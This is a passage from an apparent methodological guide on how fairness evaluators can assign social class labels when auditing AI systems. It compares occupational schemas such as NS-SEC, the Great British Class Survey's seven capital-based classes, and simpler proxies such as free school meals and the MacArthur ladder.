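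Using the main earner's job also leaves out the other parent's. If a plumber earned more than his wife, a teacher, their children count as having a lower background under the commission's question, even though one parent is a professional. An evaluator with survey data can sometimes check whether this matters. For example, Understanding Society, a large UK household survey, records the mother's job separately in the variable *Mother's SOC 2020, resp aged 14*.

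### How well the classes match real contracts

If the theory is right, people in different classes should have different kinds of employment contract. Researchers who have validated Goldthorpe's schema, such as Geoffrey Evans and Colin Mills, have concentrated on testing whether they do, which is a test of *criterion validity*. Savage and colleagues accept that the schema measures these features of employment "reasonably well", citing work by Patrick McGovern and others. This is good evidence because Savage and colleagues are critics of the schema, but it does not show how often the schema puts someone in the wrong class.

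ONS also describes Goldthorpe's schema as a good predictor of health, education and other outcomes. ONS considers NS-SEC an improvement because it has been validated more thoroughly, partly in studies that David Rose and Pevalin published.

The latest revision drew on the Labour Force Survey, a large official survey, which in early 2019 asked some 27,000 employees about their working conditions and their relations with employers. About 17,000 of them were neither managers nor supervisors, an average of about 41 for each of the 412 unit groups. The researchers had no new data on some very small groups, so they also considered whether a placement looked plausible and how the previous version had classified the job. Goldthorpe and Mills advised on the project, so it was not an independent test of the schema.

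The new evidence changed many labels. ONS classified the same survey respondents under the old and new versions:

| | Old version (SOC 2010) | New version (SOC 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Class 6, semi-routine | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| Class 7, routine | 10.8% | 14.0% |

ONS attributes 85% of the movement from Class 6 to Class 7 to the new data on employment relations. Overall, about one worker in ten changed class in the seven-class version (the eight-class version without Class 8) and about one in fifty in the three-class version, though none of them had changed jobs. Evidence about contracts can move an occupation to another class, which is a strength of the schema, but an evaluator who compares results from different years has to use the same version throughout. ONS gives detailed figures for the agreement between versions but none for how closely the classes follow contracts. Its full report on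 the revision is available only on request.

Even if the schema matched contracts perfectly, that would not show that class is a matter of contracts. Savage and colleagues object that the schema captures little of people's identities and cultural lives. They note that Goldthorpe's own research with Tak Wing Chan found only a limited link between class and cultural consumption. The schema is therefore poorly suited to the law firm's CV screener.

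### Elites, households and micro-classes

Savage and colleagues criticise the schema for having no separate elite class. The chief executive of a multinational and the finance manager of a medium-sized company can both be in L2, "higher managerial". They attribute this gap to ordinary national surveys, which contain too few members of an elite to analyse. A company with millions of users is less constrained by sample size, although it would still need to know which users belonged to the elite.

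Goldthorpe deliberately left income and wealth out of his definition of class. The wealthy artist from the first section would be a professional, along with teachers and nurses, whatever she had inherited. One defence of this choice is that a researcher can't find out how far people's jobs explain their wealth if the measure of class already includes wealth. ONS similarly says that it designed NS-SEC to help explain differences in people's lives, and that employment is not the only cause of those differences. This defence justifies leaving wealth out when testing whether a lender is biased against hourly-paid workers, but not when testing whether it favours applicants with family money.

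Some economists prefer to study income groups because pay varies within occupations. Savage and colleagues say only that this variation may be growing, and they call Robert Erikson and Goldthorpe's reply to the economists "powerful". For the lender, differences in pay within a class are useful because they let the evaluator compare hourly-paid and salaried applicants who have the same income.

Household rules raise a problem of gender because they classify both partners by one partner's job. ONS says its current rule makes a woman more likely to be the reference person than before. But where men earn more, the rule will still select the man in most couples who share a home equally. An evaluator can avoid this problem by classifying individuals, though this doesn't answer a broader objection that Savage and colleagues take from feminist critics such as Rosemary Crompton and Beverley Skeggs.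 These critics argue that classifying people by occupation hides how class works through stigma and judgements of people's worth. If a model responds to an applicant's accent or school, her job title may reveal little about that response.

Daniel Oesch compared Britain, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, and concluded that Goldthorpe's schema treats the salaried middle class as too uniform. The self-completion form for NS-SEC, for example, puts nurses and software designers in the same group. If a model favoured technical professionals over caring ones, results by class could hide the difference. Oesch also thought the schema overstated the divide between male production workers and routine sales and service workers. ONS says NS-SEC does not perpetuate the manual/non-manual divide, though it created the three-class version to approximate that divide.

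Oesch's classes would be fairly easy to add to an evaluation because the University of Lausanne provides files that convert international occupation codes into them.

David Grusky and Kim Weeden divide workers more finely, into "micro-classes" based on particular occupations. Savage and colleagues report that large surveys have found distinctive differences between these groups. In practice, though, small groups give noisy results. If an evaluator used the 412 unit groups as classes, a set of 2,000 CVs would have fewer than five per group on average. A platform with millions of records could use much finer groups, but it would then be harder to distinguish class differences from job differences.

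Occupational classes may also mean different things in different countries. Savage and colleagues point out that a "supervisor" or a "skilled worker" can have quite different qualifications, autonomy and career prospects from one country to another. They say that Erikson and Goldthorpe acknowledged this problem but disregarded it when they built their schema. The problem is much more serious for a chatbot with users around the world than for a British bank. After converting job codes between countries, someone must do the harder work of checking whether the same job has a similar contract in each.

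### What CVs and user records leave out

A CV usually gives job titles but may not say whether the person was self-employed, which in some trades affects the class assigned. ISER's *NS-SEC*, a guide from researchers at the University of Essex, notes that a plumber can belong to any of four classes, depending on whether he is an employee, supervises other plumbers, works for himself or employs 25 people.

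When only the job code is available, ONS suggests a "simplified" method as a last resort. It assigns each unit group to a single class, and agrees with the full method for 86.7% of workers in the seven-class version. That average conceals large differences, which can be calculated from ONS's figures:

| Class under the full method | Share given the same class from the job code alone |
|---|---|
| 1, higher managerial and professional | 95% |
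| 2, lower managerial and professional | 86% |
| 3, intermediate | 97% |
| 4, small employers and self-employed | 53% |
| 5, lower supervisory and technical | 70% |
| 6, semi-routine | 96% |
| 7, routine | 92% |

The simplified method puts nearly half of Class 4 in other classes, some in higher managerial and professional occupations and some in routine ones. It makes the opposite error with stonemasons, treating them all as self-employed, including those who work for an employer.

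Such errors can hide unfair treatment. Suppose a lender approves 50% of Class 4 applicants and 70% of everyone else, a disparity of 20 points. If the applicants resemble ONS's survey sample, only about 63% of those whom the simplified method places in Class 4 are actually in it. The approval rate for everyone placed in Class 4 would be about 57%, against 69% for the other applicants, so the evaluator would find a disparity of about 12 points. This assumes that the lender's decisions depend on applicants' true class and are unrelated to the labelling errors.

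Adding employment status makes a large difference. ONS's "reduced" method uses job code and employment status but not workplace size, and agrees with the full method for 98% of workers. An evaluator who can add only one question to a form should therefore ask about employment status rather than the number of colleagues. Pevalin, in *Socio-economic Classifications*, describes an unofficial version that needs only the job code and whether someone is an employee or self-employed. This version also improves on the simplified method, although he does not say by how much.

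Information about supervision is less reliable. Pevalin warns of response bias when surveys ask people whether they are supervisors, and job applicants have a reason to exaggerate. If the answer is missing, ONS's rules normally treat the employee as supervising nobody. An applicant who writes "led a team of five" could therefore be assigned to a different class from a colleague with the same duties who does not mention them.

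Job titles can also be too vague to code. ONS is trying to reduce this problem in its own surveys with *Survey Assist*, which uses a language model to ask follow-up questions.

Hiring evaluations also have a problem that better records would not solve, because current occupation indicates relevant experience as well as class. A screener for an accountancy job should prefer accountants to cleaners, so a disparity by current occupation may reflect only that experience. If the evaluator compares only accountants, most of the difference in occupational class disappears. A parent's occupation avoids this problem because it is not a qualification for the job, but the evaluator would have to ask applicants for it.

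Loan applications suit NS-SEC better because lenders often ask for both occupation and employment status. Chatbot accounts may not include occupation, in which case the company would have to survey its users before applying the schema.

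## Assigning class by economic, cultural and social resources

A *multi-capital model* describes class as a person's combination of economic, cultural and social resources. It could suit the law firm's CV screener better than an occupational schema, because two trainee solicitors with the same job may differ greatly in schooling, tastes and connections. The best-known British version comes from the Great British Class Survey, which the BBC ran with sociologists led by Mike Savage and Fiona Devine. Their analysis produced seven classes, and other sociologists have argued since 2013 about whether these groups are classes.

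### What counts as capital

Bourdieu called a resource "capital" if it gives its holder an advantage over other people. Sayer, in *What is the Question?*, points out that people at the bottom of society have plenty of culture but little cultural capital, because their activities bring them no such advantage. In an unequal society, a preference for theatre over football counts for more than the opposite preference. Knowing about plays can help someone make well-placed friends, who may help them find a better-paid job.

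People with the same amount of one kind of capital can also differ in the other two. In Sayer's example, a manager in a private company and a professional in the public sector may be equally well off but have different tastes, friends and politics.

Bourdieu's followers think occupational schemas miss such differences, and some of their evidence concerns pay. Devine and Snee (2015), in *Doing the Great British Class Survey*, describe an analysis by Friedman, Laurison and Miles of people in high-status occupations. Those who had risen from less advantaged families tended to earn less than colleagues from privileged ones, and had less capital of all three kinds. A schema based on current jobs can't show this gap, although one based on parents' jobs probably could.

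Savage and colleagues also argued that occupational class is a poor guide to taste. Mills replies that their own data contradict this. On their map of British tastes, the occupational classes run roughly in order from the museum-goers to the people who avoid museums. Savage and colleagues answer that they never denied that occupation and taste are linked, and that occupation may still not be the best predictor.

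### Volunteers and a quota sample

The BBC launched its web survey in January 2011, with more than 50 questions that took about 20 minutes to answer. By July it had 161,400 complete responses. A BBC journalist told the researchers that they had "a typical BBC news audience". Traditional professionals, such as lawyers, made up 17.9% of respondents but only 4.8% of a national sample, while routine workers made up 3.2% of respondents and 14.5% of the national sample.

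Giving more weight to underrepresented groups, a common way to correct a skewed sample, would not have worked here because the routine workers who took part had more cultural and social capital than other routine workers. Weighting their answers more heavily would have made routine workers as a whole look better connected and more interested in culture than they were.

Collecting more responses did not help either. Devine and Snee report that another 183,119 people completed the survey after the results made the news in April 2013, and 26% of them were in the "elite" class, up from 22% in the first wave. A company that gives its users a voluntary questionnaire about class should expect a similar problem, however many users it has.

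The BBC therefore paid the survey firm GfK to ask 1,026 people the same questions face to face. GfK used a quota sample, in which interviewers fill target numbers for groups such as young women or older men, without having to approach people drawn at random.

Savage and colleagues reduced the answers to six measures:

- household income
- household assets, which combine savings and the value of an owner-occupied home
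- the average status of the respondent's social contacts, from a list of 34 occupations with scores on an established scale
- the number of those occupations in which the respondent knew someone
- "highbrow" cultural capital, a score out of 30 for activities such as theatre, classical music, museums, stately homes and French restaurants
- "emerging" cultural capital, a score out of 32 for activities such as video games, social media, sport, the gym, gigs and rap

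They then standardized the measures by expressing each as a number of standard deviations from its average, which puts a person's income and taste for opera on the same scale.

The two cultural scores came from the map of tastes, which summarized 27 questions. Its first dimension separated people who did many of the activities from those who did few, and occupational class broadly followed this dimension. The second separated highbrow tastes from sport, computers and pop music, and mostly followed age.

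The emerging score probably doesn't measure capital as Bourdieu defined it. Savage and colleagues admit that they don't know exactly what advantage these activities bring. The score is also dated, because it gave people credit for using the internet. Internet use may have distinguished some Britons from others in 2011, but it would hardly distinguish chatbot users from one another.

### How latent class analysis finds groups

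Occupational schemas start with a theory of what the classes are. Savage and colleagues chose their measures in the same spirit, but left it to a statistical method, *latent class analysis*, to find the groups. It works like this:

1. The researcher assumes that the population contains some number of hidden groups, each with its own average and spread on every measure.
2. A computer searches for the group sizes, averages and spreads that make the survey's answers most probable.
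3. It then calculates each person's probability of belonging to each group and assigns her to the most probable one.

Suppose there are only two groups. Group A contains 20% of people and group B contains 80%, and answers like Anna's are six times as common in A as in B. The probability that Anna belongs to A is

(0.2 × 6) / (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6

The method would put her in A, with a 40% chance of being wrong. In the seven-class model, Savage and colleagues put the average chance of such an error at about 22%, and that figure assumes that the model itself is correct. (Strictly, they used *latent profile analysis*, the version for continuous measures such as income.)

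The web responses had almost no influence on the groups. Savage and colleagues gave each response a weight of 1/161,400, so that together they counted as one extra person alongside the 1,026 in the quota sample. They could then use the finished model to assign the web respondents to classes.

The researcher still has to choose the number of groups. More groups always allow a closer fit, so Savage and colleagues used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which penalizes complexity:

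BIC = −2 ln *L* + *k* ln *n*

Here *L* is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates, and *n* is the number of people. A lower BIC is better, and Savage and colleagues found the lowest value at seven classes.

Latent class analysis models people's answers as effects of the hidden group they belong to. Savage and colleagues, however, describe their classes as effects of the three capitals, which reverses the direction of causation. Antonoplis's objection to factor analysis therefore applies here too. If class summarizes a person's resources, a method that looks for a hidden cause of those resources is the wrong way to measure it. The method can still be useful for sorting people into groups with similar resources. Savage and colleagues seem to accept this more modest reading of their seven classes, since they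 say the classes are not "ontological or structural entities".

### The seven classes

The shares and averages below are from the quota sample, apart from the negligible weight of the web responses:

| Class | Share | Household income | Savings | Occupations known (of 34) | Highbrow score (of 30) | Emerging score (of 32) | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 6% | £89,082 | £142,458 | 16.2 | 16.9 | 14.4 | 57 |
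| Established middle class | 25% | £47,184 | £26,090 | 17.0 | 13.7 | 16.5 | 46 |
| Technical middle class | 6% | £37,428 | £65,844 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 52 |
| New affluent workers | 15% | £29,252 | £4,918 | 16.9 | 6.9 | 14.8 | 44 |
| Traditional working class | 14% | £13,305 | £9,500 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 66 |
| Emergent service workers | 19% | £21,048 | £1,138 | 14.8 | 9.6 | 17.5 | 34 |
| Precariat | 15% | £8,253 | £793 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 50 |

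The elite and the precariat are at opposite ends on most measures, but the classes between them do not rank in the same order on every measure. Members of the technical middle class have more than twice the savings of the established middle class, but know people in fewer than four of the 34 occupations. The traditional working class scores higher on highbrow culture than either the technical middle class or the new affluent workers. Its score is slightly above the national average of 10.3, although Savage and colleagues describe it as low in their summary of the classes.

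An evaluator who switched from occupation to capitals would move many people between groups. Under NS-SEC, every care worker who is an ordinary employee is in the same class. In the Great British Class Survey, care workers are among the most over-represented occupations in three classes:

| Class | Share of care workers in this class | Share of all web respondents in this class |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent service workers | 33.9% | 17.3% |
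| Traditional working class | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| Precariat | 4.0% | 0.7% |

The three shares add up to less than half, so most of these care workers belonged to the other four classes. One care worker might be a homeowner in her sixties with modest savings, and another might be a 28-year-old renter who goes to gigs. A lender that valued savings and home ownership would probably treat them very differently, but an audit by occupation would put them in the same group.

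These percentages come from the skewed web survey, because the quota sample was too small to divide by occupation. They describe 769 care workers who chose to take part, of whom only about 31 were in the precariat. Savage and colleagues themselves advise caution about routine and semi-routine jobs. Mills explains that assigning the volunteers to the right classes would not remove the bias, because people who answer online surveys are probably more curious than others in their class, and curious people may also differ in education, occupation and where they live. In a second critique, *The Great British Class Survey* (2015), he argued that the researchers had still not dealt with this bias properly. It seems safe to conclude that care workers are spread over several of the seven classes, but these figures are not a sound basis for estimating how many are in each.

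### Whether there are seven

Mills objects that the number of classes depends on how many people the researchers interviewed. He says they would have found "rather more than seven" if they had fitted the model to all 161,400 web responses at full weight.

In their reply, Savage and colleagues published the figures behind their choice:

| Number of classes | BIC | Average chance of misclassification |
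|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13,175.7 | 20.0% |
| 7 | 12,991.8 | 21.7% |
| 8 | 13,021.4 | 20.6% |
| 9 | 12,996.8 | 22.7% |

Seven classes have the lowest BIC, but nine are only 5 points behind. A rough calculation from the published figures shows that a slightly larger sample could have reversed this order. Each extra class adds 13 quantities to estimate: six averages, six spreads and the size of the class. Going from seven classes to nine therefore adds 26 quantities, which raises the BIC by 26 × ln 1,027, or about 180 points, while the closer fit lowers it by about 175. The gain in fit grows in proportion to the number of people, but the penalty grows only with its logarithm. If GfK had interviewed about 35 more people with the same pattern of answers, nine classes would have had a lower BIC than seven. The true number would be slightly higher because some of the closer fit is due to chance.

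Mills's objection would fail if Britain contained seven groups of the shape the model assumes, because the BIC would then tend to select seven classes as the sample grew. But the model assumes that each measure follows a bell curve within each class, and savings in the general population are very lopsided. In the quota sample, they averaged £20,084 with a standard deviation of £47,185. It takes several bell curves to approximate one lopsided distribution, so a large sample could produce extra "classes" even if people differed only by degree.

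Savage and colleagues say they also tried eight and nine classes but found them hard to interpret. That is a reasonable ground for choosing seven, but it makes the number partly a matter of judgement. There is also some doubt about the figures, because *Social class inequalities in educational attainment* (Connelly, Gayle and Playford, 2020) reports that a later technical note by the researchers found the lowest BIC with eight classes, which conflicts with the table in the reply.

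### The size of the elite

The elite make up 6% of the quota sample, or about 62 people. Quota samples don't provide a sound basis for calculating a margin of error, but Mills calculates that a random sample as large as the full quota sample would have a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. He thinks the real uncertainty could easily be twice as large, which would put the elite anywhere between 3% and 9% of the population.

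Savage and colleagues replied by comparing their quota sample with British Social Attitudes, a large national survey from the same year. The two samples were similar in sex, age, ethnicity and occupational class, with higher professionals making up 8.1% of one and 8.7% of the other. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that the quota sample was typical in savings, contacts or taste, on which the classes are based. Their reply included no margin of error for the elite.

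An evaluator who only wants to compare an AI model's treatment of wealthy, well-connected people with its treatment of everyone else needs to know who belongs to the elite, but may not need to know how large it is. A class model that puts a fifth of people in the wrong class on average will tend to obscure differences between classes, as the simplified version of NS-SEC did for the self-employed.

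### Age or class

The traditional working class has an average age of 66 and the emergent service workers an average age of 34. Mills thinks the analysis wrongly treats stages of life as classes. People usually think of a class as a group in which someone could spend their whole life, but many emergent service workers will presumably leave theirs when they get older, buy a home and stop going to the gym. Many members of the traditional working class are pensioners, and about 31% of that class have or had professional or managerial jobs.

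He applies the same argument to the elite, who are on average 11 years older than the established middle class and so have had longer to save and to benefit from rising house prices.

Savage and colleagues see the link with age as a merit. They say British sociologists have wrongly separated class from generation, even though popular class labels such as "yuppie" and "chav" also refer to age. They also cite evidence that 57-year-olds in the top two occupational classes earn slightly less than 46-year-olds, so age can't explain the elite's higher income. This answers Mills on income but not on wealth, because the elite have more than five times the savings of the established middle class, and Savage and colleagues accept in their reply that older people may own more expensive houses.

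The disagreement depends partly on whether today's gig-goers will still prefer rap to opera at 66, which a single survey cannot show. If they do, the emerging score reflects a generation rather than youth, and that generation might develop into a lasting class. Savage and colleagues concede that this is unclear, though they suspect that the classical canon is losing its influence.

Suppose a CV screener marks applicants down only for being older. If an evaluator sorted the applicants into the seven classes, the traditional working class would do much worse than the younger emergent service workers, and the company might try to fix a class bias that does not exist. The evaluator can guard against this by comparing people of similar age, although the traditional working class may include few 30-year-olds.

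### What the classes are supposed to explain

Mills also objects that Savage and colleagues never say what their typology is meant to explain. They reply that they are interested in class formation. They offer the seven classes as a guide to the important divisions in Britain today, especially between a wealthy elite and everyone else, and say they will accept it if later work rejects the model. Devine and Snee add that they did not design the classes to replace NS-SEC in national surveys. These aims make sense, but Savage and colleagues still do not say what result would count against the seven classes.

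Connelly and colleagues ran their own test on 617 families from the Understanding Society survey. They built classes from the parents' resources and used them to predict the children's results in GCSEs, the main exams at age 16 in England. The best model had six classes, three of them very small, with different characteristics from the original seven. Together with the pupil's sex, ethnicity, school year and parents' education, these classes explained 26% of the variation in exam results, compared with 24% for NS-SEC with the same additions.

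This is weaker evidence against the original model than it looks. Connelly and colleagues had to replace several measures, for example using the number of close friends instead of the status of a person's contacts. They also studied only parents of teenagers, and they controlled for the parents' education. Bourdieu counts education as cultural capital, so some of the capitals' contribution may have been credited to education.

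The comparison is still useful as a check on convergent validity. About two-thirds of the "established middle class" in this study were in the top NS-SEC classes, and about half of the "precariat" were in the two lowest. The association between the two classifications, measured by Cramér's V, was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), although Connelly and colleagues find the overlap striking. An evaluator could not swap one classification for the other and expect to compare the same people.

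This last objection from Mills is less of a problem for an evaluator than for Savage. An evaluator who follows the argument from purpose has already written down the harm she suspects, so she can drop any class that does not help her find it.

### Ranking people or relating classes

Bradley (2014), in *Class Descriptors or Class Relations?*, welcomes the attention to culture but thinks the model misses what makes a group a class. The model places people on a scale according to how much of each capital they hold, an approach she calls "gradational". A "relational" account defines classes by their economic links to each other, such as the link between employers and employees.

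Sayer uses rent to show what such links add. In the capitals approach, £1,000 of rent is no different from £1,000 of wages. But a landlord receives rent by controlling something that a tenant needs, so the landlord's income is the tenant's expense. The survey's question about home values covered the homes people lived in, so it would not have recorded the value of the landlord's other flats.

In their reply, Savage and colleagues agree that class must be relational. They reject the Marxist theory of exploitation, which they consider hard to apply, and rely instead on *accumulation*, in which the owners of certain assets pull steadily further ahead of people without them. Accumulation is relational in a sense, because one group's advantage is being ahead of another. But the six measures don't capture this relation. They record only the amounts people had in 2011, not how they got them or at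 whose expense.

Ignoring exploitation may not matter for most fairness evaluations, because a model can give worse advice to people with less money whether or not anybody exploited them. It matters more if the system itself manages a relation between classes, as software that screens tenants for landlords does. An evaluator who sorted people by their economic, cultural and social resources could check whether poorer tenants did worse than richer ones, but not whether the software favoured landlords over tenants in general, for example by treating every disputed debt as unpaid.

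Bradley also objects to the survey's choice of cultural activities. She sees "vigorous enjoyment" of culture in working-class communities, but the survey makes working-class people appear to lack it. She adds that the activities in these communities can sometimes lead to income or wealth, which would make them capital too. Savage and colleagues reply that they never called anyone uncultured, and that earlier research found that people with low scores were more involved with family, friends and neighbours. Their score is meant to identify activities associated with advantage. An evaluator who uses it should keep to that meaning and not report that a chatbot serves "less cultured" users badly.

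### When taste is part of the label

Mills points out that the seven classes can't explain differences in taste or social contacts, because Savage and colleagues used both to define the classes. In a letter to *The Guardian* that Devine and Snee summarize, Rose and Harrison similarly objected that class determines what people consume, not the other way around.

The same circularity can affect a fairness evaluation. If an evaluator uses taste to assign people to classes, any response the model has to taste will automatically count as a response to class. She still has to test whether the model responds to taste at all.

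Here is an invented case. A CV screener passes 50% of applicants who list highbrow hobbies and 30% of those who do not. It pays no attention to wealth. Among wealthier applicants 60% list such hobbies, and among poorer applicants 40% do:

| How the evaluator defines the groups | Higher group's pass rate | Lower group's pass rate | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hobbies | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
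| By wealth | 42% | 38% | 4 points |

Both figures are correct. The circularity becomes a problem if the evaluator reports the 20-point disparity as evidence that the screener disadvantages poorer applicants, because the disparity for poorer applicants is only 4 points.

Using taste to assign class is also a fault if the system ought to respond to taste. Suppose a chatbot recommends concerts, and an evaluator labels users who like classical music as higher-class. She will find that the chatbot recommends opera to higher-class users and gigs to lower-class users, but this shows only that it responds to what people say they like.

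At the law firm, by contrast, the suspected harm is that the screener responds to taste. A screener that scores sailing above football gives credit for signs of a privileged upbringing that have nothing to do with legal work. The class label should therefore include taste, and the 20-point disparity is the right one to report, as a disparity by perceived class origin.

Mills jokes that, if taste defines class, people could change class by switching from the Beatles to Beethoven. Savage and colleagues reply that people can't change their tastes so easily, because social position strongly shapes them. They are probably right about real life, but on a CV an applicant can do almost what Mills describes just by adding Beethoven to her interests.

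Earlier researchers avoided the circularity by measuring taste and class separately. Silva, who worked on *Culture, Class, Distinction*, a 2009 British study that followed Bourdieu's work in France, describes the method in *Class in contemporary Britain* (2015). The researchers first mapped people by their tastes and only then added occupation, education and age. Because they defined class by occupation, they could test how closely taste followed it. They found a clear link, but the tastes of different classes also overlapped a great deal, and some working-class people had almost exactly the same tastes as some professionals. Defining class partly by taste would have hidden some of that overlap. Silva doubts that the Great British Class Survey had strong enough evidence for a new model of class.

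An evaluator can likewise assign people to classes by wealth or occupation, then check whether the model's response to taste harms one class more than another. If she prefers a multi-capital model of class, she can report results for each form of capital before combining them. In the invented case, the separate results would show that the screener responds to hobbies and not to money.

Savage has since shifted his emphasis towards wealth. *Social class, wealth and multidimensional inequalities* (Savage, 2025) still defends a multidimensional view of class but treats wealth and property as its foundation. A label built mainly on wealth would have less of this problem, but it would also be less suited to the law firm.

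### Applying the model to other people

Few evaluators will have the data to use the seven classes. Connelly and colleagues could not find all the necessary measures even in Understanding Society, a survey designed for a wide range of research. A CV may list schools and hobbies but not savings or friends, and banks, which have data on savings, have little reason to ask customers whether they visit museums.

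A company that surveyed its users would need more than a short questionnaire. The BBC produced a five-question "Class Calculator" to publicize the results, but Devine and Snee say that it put substantial numbers of people in different classes than the full analysis would have. They regard it as a way to engage the public, not as a measure of class.

Results from a longer survey would be hard to compare. Connelly and colleagues could not reconstruct the original cultural and social scores because Savage and colleagues did not explain in enough detail in their 2013 article how they had produced and standardized them. The survey data are now in a public archive, so an evaluator could try to reconstruct the scores. If she instead ran a new latent class analysis on her own users, she would probably get different classes, as Connelly and colleagues did. Two companies could then each report on a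 "precariat" but mean quite different groups of people.

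## Using income, education, neighbourhood or self-placement instead

Most evaluators have neither the employment details that NS-SEC requires nor survey answers about taste and contacts, so they use something simpler. A bank already knows its applicants' incomes, a CV lists education, and a home address reveals a neighbourhood. If the evaluator can question people directly, one question is cheaper than a class questionnaire. These measures mostly treat status as a rank, and each misplaces different people:

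| Measure | What it captures | Whom it misplaces | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Money coming in now | Students from rich families, retired people with large savings | Payroll, tax or survey data |
| Education | Schooling, and some of the tastes and contacts that come with it | Older people who left school when few went to university, well-paid tradespeople | A CV or one survey question |
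| Free school meals | Low family income in childhood | Children just above the income limit | School records or a survey question |
| Area deprivation | Conditions in the neighbourhood | Poor people in rich areas, rich people in poor ones | An address and a published index |
| Housing index | Size and value of the home | Lodgers in large houses, rich people in small flats | An address and property records |
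| MacArthur ladder | Where people think they stand | People whose friends are unusually rich or poor | One survey question |

### Income, education and free school meals

Income, education and wealth overlap, but the Social Mobility Commission's *Technical annex A* (2022) treats them as separate dimensions, partly because each can affect a child's prospects in its own way. The commission considers parents' education easier to measure than their occupation or income, and has particular trouble finding good British data on wealth.

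In hiring audits, education has the same drawback as current occupation, because an employer may have good reason to prefer graduates. An evaluator can avoid this problem by asking about parents' education.

Studies of English pupils often use eligibility for free school meals, which depends on low family income or certain benefits. According to the Social Mobility Commission, this identifies roughly the poorest 15% of pupils and leaves everyone else in one group. Suppose a tutoring app serves the poorest 40% of pupils badly and everyone else well. Then 25 of every 85 pupils in the comparison group would be badly served, and the measured disparity would be about 29% smaller than the true one. The measure also can't distinguish a family that is always poor from one whose income fell for a few months.

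### Which questions people will answer

In 2016 the British government looked for questions employers could ask staff about their backgrounds. The Cabinet Office's *Annex A* (2018) describes how 43 employers and other experts rated 26 possible measures, from time spent in care to central heating in the childhood home. The government then tried 12 of them on the Senior Civil Service, and 2,896 of its about 4,200 members replied.

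| Question | Share who answered | Recommendation to employers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of secondary school | 99.1% | Collect | Easy to answer and to compare with national figures |
| Housing tenure at age 14 | 98.1% | Do not collect | Overlaps with other measures |
| Parents' highest qualification | 97.7% | Collect | Easy to answer, and gives more than two groups |
| Free school meals | 94.9% | Collect if staff are young enough | Did not apply to a quarter of respondents |
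| Self-assessed background | 91.1% | Civil Service only | Subjective, with nothing to compare it against |
| Main earner's occupation | 89.0%, for the least answered of its four questions | Collect | Widely used and comparable with national surveys |
| Name of secondary school | 87.6% | Do not collect | Intrusive, and hard to match to school data |
| Postcode at age 14 | 85.7% | Do not collect | Intrusive, and not a measure of individual disadvantage |

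The pilot also included a question on whether a parent had completed a degree, but the Cabinet Office preferred the one on parents' highest qualification because it gives more detail. In the other three questions, respondents reported whether they had been in care, had been registered carers as children, or had ever had refugee or asylum status. Nearly everyone answered these, but fewer than 1% said yes to any of them, so most employers would learn very little from them.

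Response rates do not fully explain the recommendations. More people answered the question about housing tenure than the one about employer size, which the occupational measure needs, yet the Cabinet Office kept occupation and dropped tenure. The experts rated postcode as highly as eligibility for free school meals, but it failed in the pilot. Some respondents disliked giving an address where their family still lived, and the researchers could not link old postcodes to deprivation data from the respondents' childhoods, so they had to use current data about those areas.

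These response rates are probably higher than an evaluator could expect from job applicants. Nearly a third of the officials did not reply at all, in some cases, the Cabinet Office thinks, because the questions made them uncomfortable. Those who did reply already had senior jobs, whereas an applicant might worry that her answers would count against her.

To audit a CV screener, someone must also link each applicant's answers to the screener's decision, even if recruiters never see the answers. The pilot did not test this. The Cabinet Office expected employers to use the answers anonymously and never to base individual recruitment decisions on them.

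Small changes of wording can also move people between groups. The Cabinet Office cites a 2012 finding that 14% of pupils eligible for free school meals were not claiming them. In interviews for the Government Statistical Service's *Development of the socio-economic background harmonised standard* (2023), the word "eligible" confused some people who might have qualified but had never received the meals. The researchers tested "received" in a survey with 843 responses, but went back to "eligible" because a significant portion of respondents knew they had qualified without receiving the meals. An evaluator who combines school records of meals received with survey answers about eligibility would classify such people differently depending on the source.

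The harmonised standard includes the four measures that the Cabinet Office had recommended to employers, but neither postcode nor self-assessment.

### The MacArthur ladder

Language-technology researchers have come to favour self-assessment more than the British government did. Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024), in *Impoverished Language Technology*, searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for terms such as "social class" and "income". They found 78 papers, but only about 20 did more than mention the subject in passing. Of these, nine used income, five used education (some used both), and one used restaurant prices. Eight assigned status by country, state, county or neighbourhood. Five referred explicitly to classes, but none of them measured class objectively.

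Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend that researchers who recruit participants ask about objective circumstances such as income, education and occupation. They estimate that measuring status accurately takes at least four questions, some of them intrusive, since asking about salaries is rude in many countries. If that is too many questions or too intrusive, they suggest the MacArthur scale, a single question in which people mark their own rung on a social ladder. The scale measures people's sense of their own rank, which the objective questions miss and which has psychological effects even among people in similar circumstances.

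Cercas Curry and Hovy followed this advice in *The AI Gap*, the 2025 study that grouped chatbot users by their rung on the ladder. This improved on labelling people by their county's average income, because the label came from the users themselves. But the ladder measures perceived rank, and Cercas Curry and colleagues leave open whether perceived rank predicts people's language better than objective position does.

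The Cabinet Office's pilot asked officials a yes-or-no question about their origins instead of using a ladder, and 28% said that they came from a lower socio-economic background. Around 70% of those from routine or manual homes said so, compared with 11% of those whose main earner had been a manager or professional. Self-description and the main earner's occupation therefore agree to some extent. However, about two-thirds of the officials came from managerial or professional homes, and a rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that people from these homes made up a quarter of everyone who claimed a lower background.

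Some of these officials may have had good reasons, such as a parent who became a manager late or a family with heavy debts. Others may have compared themselves with richer colleagues. Several respondents asked whom they were meant to be "lower" than, and the Cabinet Office changed the question to specify "people in general". This problem is bigger for a company with chatbot users in many countries, because people who place themselves on the third rung in Norway and in India may live very different lives.

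### Labelling people by where they live

Area deprivation indexes score small neighbourhoods (about 1,500 residents each in England) on conditions such as income. They are popular with evaluators because they require only an address. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes using two such indexes to audit a hospital-risk model at the University of California, Davis.

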